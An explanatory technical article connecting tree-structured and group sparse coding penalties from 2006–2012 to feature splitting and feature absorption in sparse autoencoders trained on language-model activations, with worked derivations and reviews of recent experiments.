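# Structured and hierarchical sparse coding (2010–2012) and the problem of feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

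## What are sparse coding and sparse autoencoders?

Sparse coding describes each item of data as a combination of a few building blocks from a large set. For example, it represents an image patch as the sum of a few edges and textures, or a document as a mixture of a few topics. Researchers in neuroscience, statistics and image processing have worked on the method since the 1990s. Around 2010, some of them arranged the building blocks in groups or in a tree, so that a description could use a specific block only if it also used a more general one.

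A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that does nearly the same job as sparse coding, but much faster. Since 2023 researchers have trained these networks on the internal activity of language models, hoping that each building block would match a concept a person can recognise. Many do, but when a general concept and a more specific version of it occur together, the autoencoder often detects only the specific one. The tree structures of 2010 seem like they could have prevented this fault, but checking whether they would have takes a calculation, which needs some notation first.

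### Few atoms out of many

Take a signal $x$, a list of $m$ numbers such as the pixels of an image patch. A dictionary $D$ is a matrix with $p$ columns of the same length, and each column is an atom. A code $\alpha$ is a list of $p$ coefficients, one for each atom, so that $D\alpha$ is the weighted sum of atoms that should resemble $x$. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, a central paper of the tree-structured line, look for the code that solves

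$$\min_{\alpha}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x-D\alpha\|_2^2+\lambda\,\psi(\alpha).$$

The first term is half the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the code, and $\lambda$ sets how much error one accepts in exchange for a simpler code.

The most direct penalty is L0, the number of nonzero coefficients. Minimising it exactly means searching through subsets of atoms, which is infeasible for large dictionaries, so researchers either search greedily or use a substitute, usually L1. L1 is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and it makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Both penalties are flat, meaning that they add up a separate term for each atom, regardless of which atoms appear together.

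L0 and L1 penalties both set small coefficients to exactly zero, but L1 also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. This is easiest to see when the atoms are orthogonal and have length one, because one can then solve for each coefficient separately. Let $c$ be the inner product of the signal with an atom. Under L1, the best coefficient is $c$ moved towards zero by $\lambda$, or zero if $|c|\le\lambda$, an operation called soft thresholding. Under L0, the best coefficient is $c$ if $|c|>\sqrt{2\lambda}$ and zero otherwise. With $\lambda=1$, an inner product of 3 becomes 2 under L1 and stays 3 under L0, while 0.8 becomes zero under both.

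Dictionaries often have more atoms than the signal has dimensions, so the atoms overlap and many codes reproduce the same signal perfectly. For example, with the atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, the signal $(1.2,1.6)$ can be written with coefficients of 1.2 and 1.6 on the first two atoms, or with a coefficient of 2 on the third alone. The L0 penalty is 2 for the two-atom code and 1 for the one-atom code, and the L1 penalties are 2.8 and 2. Minimizing either penalty therefore selects the third atom, even if the signal arose from two separate causes that happened to occur together.

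L1 also needs a limit on the length of the atoms. Double an atom and halve its coefficient, and the reconstruction stays the same while the penalty falls by half. Repeat this often enough and the penalty disappears without the code becoming any sparser. The standard remedy is to hold every atom at length one. (L0 has no such loophole, since rescaling a coefficient does not change whether it is zero.)

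### Learning the dictionary

A ready-made dictionary is enough for some purposes. Image processing, for example, used wavelets for years, which are families of small waves at different scales. Dictionary learning instead learns the atoms from the data. Given $n$ signals, it searches for a single dictionary and $n$ codes that together minimise the average of the objective above.

The usual procedure alternates between two steps. The first holds the atoms fixed and solves for the code of each signal. A common algorithm for this step, ISTA, repeatedly adjusts the code in the direction that reduces the error and then applies soft thresholding; FISTA is an accelerated version. The second step holds the codes fixed and adjusts the atoms to reduce the error, keeping their lengths within bounds. Jenatton and colleagues typically made about five passes over the atoms before returning to the codes.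 With an L1 penalty, each step is a convex problem but the joint problem is not, so the procedure is not guaranteed to find the best dictionary. Jenatton and colleagues report that their runs did not seem to get stuck in bad solutions, though this is evidence only about their data.

Soft thresholding is the proximal operator of the L1 norm, meaning the shrinkage step that this penalty induces. Replacing L1 with another convex penalty requires changing only this step of the algorithm. Much of the work of 2010 went into finding the right shrinkage step for tree-structured penalties.

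### More concepts than dimensions

At every layer, a language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Most of these individual numbers, or neurons, do not stand for a single concept. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

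A leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction with only a little interference, provided that few concepts are present at once. In one experiment, the directions for five features, each absent 90% of the time, formed a pentagon in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is very unclear how far such results carry over to real networks.

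Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) state the assumption compactly in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. An activation is approximately a weighted sum of unit-length directions, with at most $k$ nonzero weights. There are far more directions than dimensions, and no two directions overlap by more than a small amount. Under this assumption, finding the concepts is dictionary learning with activations in place of image patches. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) state this equivalence explicitly in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues agree about the mathematics, but leave open whether models are really composed of such features or whether the features are only a convenient description.

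### An encoder instead of an optimisation

Solving a new optimisation problem for every input becomes impractical at large scale. One dictionary that Jenatton and colleagues used for image patches had 151 atoms. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million atoms on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

A sparse autoencoder replaces the optimisation by a trained encoder, which computes the code in one pass:

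$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each hidden unit of the network is a latent. Its row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines which activations make it fire, and its column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its atom, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these together by gradient descent. Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for both the encoder and decoder, but Bricken and colleagues used separate matrices, as most later work does. With separate matrices, a latent can respond to one pattern and add a different one to the reconstruction.

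The function $\sigma$ makes the code sparse. With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the training loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the L1 norm of the code. Sparse autoencoder papers usually drop the factor of one half from the squared error, so their $\lambda$ corresponds to $\lambda/2$ in the older objective. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents in advance, so the L1 term is no longer needed. Gao and colleagues recommend TopK partly because it avoids the L1 term, which shrinks every positive activation towards zero, as in the calculation with 3 and 2 above.

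ReLU codes are never negative. TopK codes can be negative in principle, but Gao and colleagues add a ReLU to prevent this and find that adding it makes almost no difference. Ordinary sparse coding allows both positive and negative codes unless one adds a non-negativity constraint.

Learned inference has a long history in sparse coding, as *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, but a single pass through an encoder is not guaranteed to find the best code. The shortfall is called the amortisation gap. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that under standard conditions the gap cannot be zero once two or more features may be active together. They illustrate the reason with three possible features projected onto a plane. The encoder multiplies by a matrix before it applies $\sigma$, so the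 inputs to $\sigma$ still lie in two dimensions, and a simple cut-off on each latent cannot recover all the original points.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before choosing the autoencoder, partly because it scales and partly because they feared that the classical methods were "too strong". An optimiser might recover features that the language model cannot access, because the model's own layers are about as simple as the autoencoder's encoder. This worry is reasonable. O'Neill and colleagues found that somewhat more powerful encoders gave more interpretable features on GPT-2, but this is only weak evidence against it, because a feature that makes sense to a person is not necessarily one that the model uses.

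A latent can be inactive for two reasons. The code that minimises the objective may leave it out, or the encoder may have failed to find a minimising code that includes it. One can tell these apart by keeping the learned atoms and computing the code with an optimiser instead of the encoder. O'Neill and colleagues include this procedure in their comparisons.

Researchers still disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting a concept named in advance and at steering a model towards one. They argue that the method's strength is discovering concepts nobody had thought to name. Even for that use, a latent that fires on most cases of a concept but misses the rest can mislead anyone trying to interpret it.

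### Parents and children

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) define a hierarchy by when features occur. One feature is the child of another if the parent is present every time the child is. In their example, the feature "starts with S" is the parent of the feature "short". "Starts with S" is present whenever the token is "short", but it also occurs on "sand" and thousands of other tokens.

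An ideal autoencoder would have one latent for the parent feature and another for the child. Only the parent latent would fire on "sand", both would fire on "short", and neither would fire on "table". In the data, the child feature never occurs without its parent.

A flat penalty does not encode that fact. Mencattini and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Lubana and colleagues, point out that minimising squared error plus a penalty amounts to finding the most probable code, if the noise is Gaussian and codes have a prior probability proportional to $\exp(-\lambda\psi(\alpha))$. They use this to show that the objective implies that neighbouring image patches are independent. The same algebra applies to the atoms. With L1, the prior is a product of one factor for each atom, so under it the presence of "short" does not change the probability of "starts with S", even though in the data "short"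 always starts with S.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) attribute two faults to this mismatch. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a general one. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some cases, such as "short", because a narrower latent activates instead.

The ancestors and descendants in the older papers closely resemble parents and children, but they are not exactly the same. Jenatton and colleagues assume a tree of atoms that the researcher specifies in advance, and they expect the learned atoms to fit it. Chanin and colleagues describe a hierarchy that is a pattern in the data, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder is not given a tree.

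Much of the remaining vocabulary translates directly, but the word "feature" can be confusing because many papers on autoencoders use it for the latents themselves. It is safer to use "feature" only for the direction in the data, which a latent may or may not recover.

| Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoders | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| signal | activation vector | the input to reconstruct |
| dictionary | decoder matrix | all the atoms together |
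| atom, dictionary element | decoder vector of a latent | one direction available to the reconstruction |
| code, decomposition | latent activations | how much of each atom one input uses |
| nonzero pattern | set of active latents | which atoms one input uses |
| solving for the code | encoder pass | how the code comes about |
| regulariser | sparsity loss, or TopK | what keeps the code sparse |
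| ancestor and descendant atoms | parent and child features | general and specific; a tree given in advance on the left, a pattern in the data on the right |

### Timeline

- 2006: Yuan and Lin publish the group lasso, a penalty that keeps or drops whole groups of coefficients together.
- 2009: Zhao and colleagues publish a norm whose groups are nested, so that the surviving coefficients form a tree.
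- 2010–2011: Jenatton and colleagues use the tree norm to learn dictionaries, first in a short conference paper and then in the longer version.
- 2023: Cunningham and colleagues in September, and Bricken and colleagues in October, publish sparse autoencoders trained on language models.
- 2024: Chanin and colleagues name feature absorption.
- 2024–2025: Matryoshka sparse autoencoders appear, which must reconstruct the input from nested portions of the dictionary; the paper by Bussmann and colleagues follows in March 2025.
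- 2025–2026: Several groups build hierarchy into the autoencoder itself, some with an explicit tree. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead turns to matching pursuit, an old greedy method that picks atoms one at a time.

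## Why does a plain sparsity penalty hide general features behind specific ones?

Researchers noticed feature splitting before they noticed absorption. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same one-layer language model. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing any data as letters and digits. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more.

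One of the three latents fired mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to ordinary text. Together they seemed to cover what the single latent had covered. At first they had looked like a bug, because the most obvious base64 latent failed to fire on some base64 strings. The language model's predictions also reflected the distinctions between them. After a token made of digits, the model gave further digits a low probability, since the tokenizer would have merged neighbouring digits into one token.

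Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of very fine features, which a small dictionary represents coarsely and a large one represents in more detail. If so, splitting is mostly harmless. They also found that the refinement was "more complex than a tree", because latents could merge as well as split as the dictionary grew. This is a difficulty for any method that assumes a tree.

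Chanin and colleagues give an even simpler example of harmless splitting from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. One of these autoencoders splits "starts with L" between two latents. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L". Researchers can combine the two to get the general concept, and the split also preserves the difference in case, which a single latent would have blurred.

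Chanin and colleagues counted such splits using k-sparse probing. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier, trained on labelled examples, that can use only $k$ latents. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the fraction of flagged tokens that start with L) and recall (the fraction of L tokens that are flagged). For L, going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, adding latents hardly changed F1. They counted a split whenever one more latent raised F1 by over 0.03, and found more splits in autoencoders with fewer active latents.

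### How the parent falls silent

Absorption creates exceptions that do not follow a rule like upper and lower case. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "short" have the directions $s$ and $h$, which are orthogonal unit vectors. Ignoring everything else the language model represents, the activation is $s$ on the token "sand" and $s+h$ on "short". A dictionary with the atoms $s$ and $h$ reconstructs both activations perfectly, using one latent for "sand" and two for "short".

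If we replace the atom $h$ with $s+h$, the child latent can reproduce "short" on its own. But if the parent latent still fires there, the reconstruction contains $s$ twice, so the parent's encoder row must also change, from $s$ to $s-h$. The new row's inner product with "sand" is still 1, but with "short" it is $1-1=0$. The reconstruction stays exact on both tokens, and "short" now needs one latent instead of two.

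The parent latent now detects "starts with S, except short". Its atom is still exactly $s$, and the examples on which it fires most strongly all start with S, so the usual ways of inspecting a latent don't reveal the problem. This solution requires separate encoder and decoder matrices. It also requires the hierarchy, because if "short" could occur without "starts with S", the atom $s+h$ would add the parent's direction where it does not belong and increase the reconstruction error.

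### Why the loss rewards it

Chanin and colleagues turn this into a proof by moving gradually from the correct dictionary to the absorbed one. Let the parent feature $f_1$ and the child feature $f_2$ again be orthogonal unit vectors, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent has encoder row $f_1-\delta f_2$ and atom $f_1$. The child latent has encoder row $f_2$ and atom $f_2+\delta f_1$. There are no offsets, and the encoder uses ReLU.

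| Input | Probability | Parent latent | Child latent | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parent only, $f_1$ | $p_{10}$ | $1$ | $0$ | $1$ |
| parent and child, $f_1+f_2$ | $p_{11}$ | $1-\delta$ | $1$ | $2-\delta$ |
| neither | $p_{00}$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

When both features are present, the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The other two inputs are also exact, and the hierarchy rules out a child without its parent. Only the sparsity term can change, and its expected value is

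$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sp}}=p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10},\qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{sp}}}{d\delta}=-p_{11}.$$

If the child ever occurs, each increase in $\delta$ lowers the loss. If the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the expected L1 norm falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

The proof needs a small correction because it lets the child's atom grow to length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, while L1 training normally holds every atom at length one. If the atom is scaled back to length one, the child latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1, and the L1 norm for an input with both features becomes $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This norm still decreases steadily, from 2 to about 1.41, as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so the conclusion still holds, but full absorption reduces the norm by only about 0.59 instead of 1.

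An L0 penalty counts active latents instead of summing their activations, but it also favors full absorption. Two latents are active for every $\delta$ below 1, so partial absorption does not reduce the penalty. At $\delta=1$, the count drops to one.

The proof compares dictionaries along a single path that starts from a perfect one, so it does not show that a dictionary with full absorption is the best possible one, or that training would reach it. Chanin and colleagues state this condition, and they ran small experiments to see what training does.

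### Toy experiments

Chanin and colleagues' main experiment used four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present with probability 0.25 and each of the others with probability 0.05, and every feature had strength 1 when present. They trained an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty, using 100 million samples. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four in both the encoder and the decoder.

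They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, while keeping its overall rate at 5%. The latent for feature 0 now fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the atom for feature 1 became a mixture of both directions. The latents for the two independent features did not change. Since only the nesting differed between the two runs, this is good evidence that nesting caused the changes.

Real features vary in strength, so a further experiment varied the parent's strength. A single atom with fixed proportions cannot match a changing ratio of parent to child. The trained autoencoder used partial absorption instead. When both features had strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at 0.22. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the parent latent did not fire. The values 1.27 and 0.22 fit the formula for atoms of length one with $\delta$ at about 0.78, since $\sqrt{1+0.78^2}$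 is about 1.27 and $1-0.78$ is 0.22.

The effect does not require strict nesting either. When the child feature appeared without the parent in 5% of its occurrences, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features, compared with 1 on inputs with only the parent.

The last variant replaced the L1 penalty with batch TopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per input across a batch. It used twelve features and an average budget of two latents per input. Absorption appeared again, although no term in the loss shrank the activations. The budget probably mattered, because at the firing rates Chanin and colleagues chose, 2.14 features are present on average. The correct dictionary therefore needs slightly more latents than the budget allows, while a dictionary with full absorption needs only 1.9. The experiment shows that a tight budget is enough to cause absorption, but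 not that TopK would cause it if the budget were larger than the correct dictionary needs.

### "Short" in Gemma 2

The example of "short" comes from a Gemma Scope autoencoder trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. It has about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 59 are active on each token. Latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most S words that Chanin and colleagues tried, but not on "short", although the language model can spell the word and a linear probe on the same activations classifies it correctly.

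Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" in its various spellings. Its atom has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for "starts with S" (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle), about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on the words it does detect, so the two contribute a similar amount of the S direction.

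A small overlap between two directions could be an accident, so Chanin and colleagues tested whether the language model uses it. They gave the model a few examples of words followed by their first letters, then prompted it for the first letter of "short". They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5.

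Latent 1085 might have mattered because of something else it represents about the word. To rule this out, they removed only the S direction from its atom and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. This second ablation makes the case convincing because it links the behaviour to the component that, according to the theory, the child has taken over.

In a related experiment cited by Chanin and colleagues, Bussmann and others found similar components by training a second autoencoder on the atoms of the first. The second autoencoder split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

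### How common is it?

One case does not tell how often absorption happens, so Chanin and colleagues built a metric around the first-letter task. For each letter, they find the main latent, or the group of latents if the letter has split. They collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent but the linear probe is right. On each such token (or a sample of 200 if there are more), they estimate the effect of ablating every active latent. The token counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the runner-up by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe exceeds 0.025. Then

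$$\text{absorption rate}=\frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly as that letter}}.$$

They chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work just as well. The rate probably understates the problem because it misses cases where the parent latent fires weakly instead of not firing, and cases where several child latents share the parent's direction. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of the model's 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model moves the spelling information from the word to the position where it will write the answer, so ablating anything at the word no longer has an effect.

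Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, most of which were Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They also trained a smaller set on the early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK autoencoders on Llama. Absorption rates varied a lot between letters but showed no obvious trend across layers.

Absorption rates were higher in wider autoencoders and in sparser ones. The proof would suggest both results, since a wider dictionary has room for more specific latents such as "short", and a stronger sparsity penalty means that each activation saved lowers the loss by more. Allowing more latents to fire reduces absorption, but the best latent for each letter then fires on more of the wrong tokens as well as more of the right ones. No setting of width and sparsity produced latents that matched the linear probe.

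Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark that compares over 200 autoencoders on eight measures, altered the absorption metric. David Chanin is among its authors. The new version drops the ablations, which makes it usable at every layer. It instead measures how much of the probe's direction each latent adds to the reconstruction, meaning its activation times the overlap between its atom and that direction. If the main latents add $M$ in total and the other latents with a positive overlap add $A$, the score for a token is

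$$\frac{A}{A+M}.$$

The benchmark computes this score only on tokens where the probe is right and the main latents supply less than the full amount; all other tokens score zero. If the main latents supply 0.6 and other latents 0.3, the score is a third, whereas the original metric would have recorded no absorption because the main latents are still active. The benchmark therefore detects partial and shared absorption, which Karvonen and colleagues often saw when they inspected cases by hand.

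The benchmark score no longer shows whether the language model uses the absorbed component. The published settings also effectively disable the metric's filters. The minimum share for absorbing latents is zero, the minimum cosine similarity is −1, and the number of absorbing latents can be as large as the dictionary. Any latent that happens to overlap slightly with the letter's direction adds to the score, and many do in a crowded space. A score of 0.2 on the benchmark therefore doesn't mean the same thing as an absorption rate of 0.2 in the original paper.

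Even so, the benchmark results show the same broad pattern. On the middle layer of Gemma 2, absorption grew worse as dictionaries widened from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and it fell as more latents were active. Matryoshka autoencoders were the only type in which absorption worsened only slightly with width. Plain ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty did worst of the seven types. Part of the effect of width could come from undertraining the larger dictionaries, because every dictionary was trained on the same 500 million tokens. The patterns on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, were substantially different, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to its weaker ability to handle concepts such as spelling.

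### A boundary for a different kind of absorption

Two preprints from September 2026 complicate this account. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for when absorption gives the lowest loss, but they use "absorption" in a different sense. They consider a family of features such as fruit, with a parent direction $v$ and children such as apple, banana and pear. Each child has the direction $u_i=v+\alpha r_i$, where $r_i$ is specific to that child and at right angles to $v and to every other child's $r_j$. When $k$ children are present, the signal is the sum of their directions.

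A dictionary of children reconstructs this signal exactly with $k$ latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$ under an L0 penalty. A dictionary that contains only the parent needs one latent but loses everything specific, so it costs $\alpha^2k+\lambda$. The parent alone is cheaper once

$$\lambda\ \ge\ \lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2=0.25$, the boundary is at 0.5 for two active children and at about 0.31 for five. With a single active child there is no boundary, because using the parent latent does not reduce the sparsity penalty and still leaves an error.

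Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean the collapse of apple, banana and pear into "fruit", so that specific features disappear behind a general one. This is nearly the reverse of what happens to "short", where a specific feature hides a general one. Their child atoms $v+\alpha r_i$ already contain the parent's direction, so the dictionary they treat as free of absorption resembles the fully absorbed one in Chanin and colleagues' proof. Zhang and colleagues' model also never produces a parent without a child, so it cannot describe a parent latent that fires on "sand" and misses "short".

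Zhang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. In an appendix, they distinguish three notions of absorption and say that their theorem does not predict skipped cases like "short". They link the skipping to the dynamics of the L1 penalty, but that explanation seems too narrow because TopK autoencoders also skipped cases.

The evidence for the boundary is mixed. In simulations, the predicted transition was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings, but that check compares the same two costs that define the boundary. Trained TopK autoencoders came close to the predicted transition in 12 of 16 settings. For Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction that the threshold and a measure of collapse would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower. They found +0.41, and traced the result largely to the number of children in each family.

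They then developed a different measure, the gap between how well the dictionary matches the parent's direction and how well it matches the children's. After settling the definition, they tested it on families they had not used before, drawn from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and randomly regrouping the families did not reproduce them. This supports some link between a family's geometry and the dictionary. It is weaker evidence about which atom is responsible, because adding the parent's direction to the language model's activations changed its predictions as much as adding a child's direction did.

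### Autoencoders that recover almost nothing

In the other preprint, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) investigates whether training reaches the dictionaries that theory describes. The preprint reports part of an experiment that Lionel Levine had specified in advance in a research agenda. Levine proves in the agenda that, for two nested features and exact optimisation of each code, the best dictionary has one atom for the parent and one for the parent and child combined. This is the absorbed dictionary again, and Levine calls the combined atom a merge.

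The experiment has 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each is present with probability 1/32, and a chosen share of them form parent-child pairs in which the child never appears without its parent. The autoencoders use ReLU and a plain L1 penalty. Plascencia trained 20 from different starting points in each of ten settings, 200 in total. An autoencoder recovers the dictionary if every feature has its own atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A merge is an atom that lies very close to a combination of two features without being too similar to either.

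None of the 200 fits recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merge. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the median similarity between a feature and its closest atom was only about 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. The codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. A more common training method also produced no recoveries or merges in 3,300 further fits across all 165 settings of the original plan.

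The autoencoders failed just as badly when no features were nested. With the more usual training method, the best setting without nesting matched 4.6% of features, and the best with full nesting matched 4.5%. Something other than hierarchy prevented recovery, so the experiment can hardly show how hierarchy would affect an otherwise sound dictionary. The proof by Chanin and colleagues starts from a correct dictionary, which these autoencoders never came close to learning, so the results don't show that absorption is a theoretical artefact.

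The settings are also harder than those of the main toy experiment on absorption. Without nesting, about eight features are present at a time in 64 dimensions, compared with an average of 0.4 in 50 dimensions in that experiment. Plascencia used a single random set of feature directions and left out common aids such as restarting latents that have stopped firing. Other types of autoencoder might do better. Nesting a pair also reduces the child's frequency from 1 in 32 inputs to 1 in 1,024, so even a clear effect of nesting would have been difficult to interpret.

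The definition of a merge is also strict. For a parent and child at right angles, the child's atom counts as merged only once $\delta$ reaches about 0.48, because at smaller values its similarity to the child is still above 0.9. The definition depends only on the atoms, so it would not cover a parent latent that fires a little too weakly.

The experiment shows that low reconstruction error does not prove that an autoencoder has found the true features. It also gives a reason to be careful when applying theorems about optimal dictionaries to trained autoencoders, which may learn different dictionaries. Plascencia notes that the result does not mean that training missed the minimum of its own loss. The theorem concerns two features and exactly optimised codes, while the experiment has 256 features and a trained encoder.

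The encoder seems a plausible cause. In all ten settings, between about 75 and 123 latents were active on an average input. The L1 problem in 64 dimensions always has an optimal solution with at most 64 active atoms, so the codes were far from the sparsest available, even for the atoms that training had found. Some of the extra activations may be tiny, since anything above $10^{-8}$ counted as active. Plascencia lists comparisons with exact coding among the next steps, and these could test whether the encoder is responsible.

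## How do group and tree penalties tie atoms together?

Statisticians had a practical reason to move beyond flat penalties, which can keep part of a variable and drop the rest. Suppose a regression predicts income from several variables, including a person's region, which has five possible values. Region is usually coded as four columns of zeros and ones, each with its own coefficient. An L1 penalty applies to each coefficient separately, so the regression might keep two of the columns and drop the other two, which is awkward because a researcher either records the region or doesn't.

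### Groups that enter and leave together

Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, developed a penalty that decides about all four columns at once, the group lasso. Bakin had proposed the same kind of objective in 1999. A predictor in a regression plays the role of an atom, and the variable to predict plays the role of the signal. Divide the atoms into groups that do not overlap, and let $\alpha_g$ be the vector of the $p_g$ coefficients in group $g$. The penalty is

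$$\psi(\alpha)=\sum_{g}\sqrt{p_g}\,\|\alpha_g\|_2 .$$

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares. For a group of one atom, it is the absolute value of that atom's coefficient, so the group lasso with one atom per group is the same as L1. The factor $\sqrt{p_g}$ compensates for group size, since a large group of irrelevant atoms matches more of the noise than a small group does.

When the atoms within a group are orthogonal and have length one, the best coefficients have a simple formula. Let $c_g$ be the vector of inner products between the group's atoms and whatever part of the signal the other groups leave unexplained. Then

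$$\alpha_g=\left(1-\frac{\lambda\sqrt{p_g}}{\|c_g\|_2}\right)_{+}c_g ,$$

where the plus sign means that a negative factor becomes zero. This is soft thresholding applied to the length of a whole vector. Either the group is too weak and all its coefficients become zero, or they all shrink by the same proportion.

For example, in a group of two atoms with $\lambda\sqrt{p_g}=1$, inner products of 3 and 0.5 form a vector of length 3.04, so the group lasso multiplies both by 0.67 and returns 2.01 and 0.34. L1 with the same threshold returns 2 and 0. The group lasso keeps the second atom, despite its small inner product, because the first atom's is large.

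Group and tree penalties both tie atoms together through the shape of the L2 norm. When both coefficients in a group of two are zero, increasing either by a small amount $\varepsilon$ increases the norm by $\varepsilon$, and a weak atom does not reduce the error enough to offset this. But if the first coefficient is already 3, increasing the second by $\varepsilon$ raises the norm from 3 to $\sqrt{9+\varepsilon^2}$, or about $3+\varepsilon^2/6$, which is a negligible increase for small $\varepsilon$.

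The group lasso is symmetric, however. Inner products of 0.5 and 3 give coefficients of 0.34 and 2.01, so a strong match with either atom can activate the other. Rotating the coefficients within a group does not change their L2 norm. Yuan and Lin wanted this property because the choice of variables should not depend on how the researcher coded the regions. But the symmetry makes the group lasso unsuitable for a hierarchy, where the child must activate the parent but not the reverse. If "starts with S" and "short" formed a group, the word "sand" would activate the first atom strongly, and any slight accidental match with "short" would then activate that atom as well.

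A group penalty can leave more individual atoms active than L1 does, even when it selects fewer groups. In *The composite absolute penalties family for grouped and hierarchical variable selection*, Zhao, Rocha and Yu (2009) simulated regressions with 80 observations and 100 predictors in ten groups, only three of which mattered. They estimated the groups by clustering the predictors. On average, L1 kept about 14 predictors from 6.2 groups, while the group lasso kept 38 predictors from 4.1 groups. The group lasso still had a much lower model error, 1.05 compared with 1.86. Its error stayed below 1.2 even when the clustering used half or one and a half times the true number of groups, so grouping helped even when the groups were inexact.

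### Groups that overlap

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, wanted to select groups and also atoms within them. Their sparse group lasso adds an L1 term to the group penalty:

$$\lambda_1\sum_{g}\|\alpha_g\|_2+\lambda_2\|\alpha\|_1 .$$

With orthonormal atoms, one can again solve for the coefficients directly, by soft-thresholding each inner product with $\lambda_2$ and then shrinking the resulting vector as a group with $\lambda_1$. If $\lambda_2=1$ and $\lambda_1=0.5$, the first step turns the inner products 3 and 0.5 into 2 and 0, and the second turns these into 1.5 and 0.

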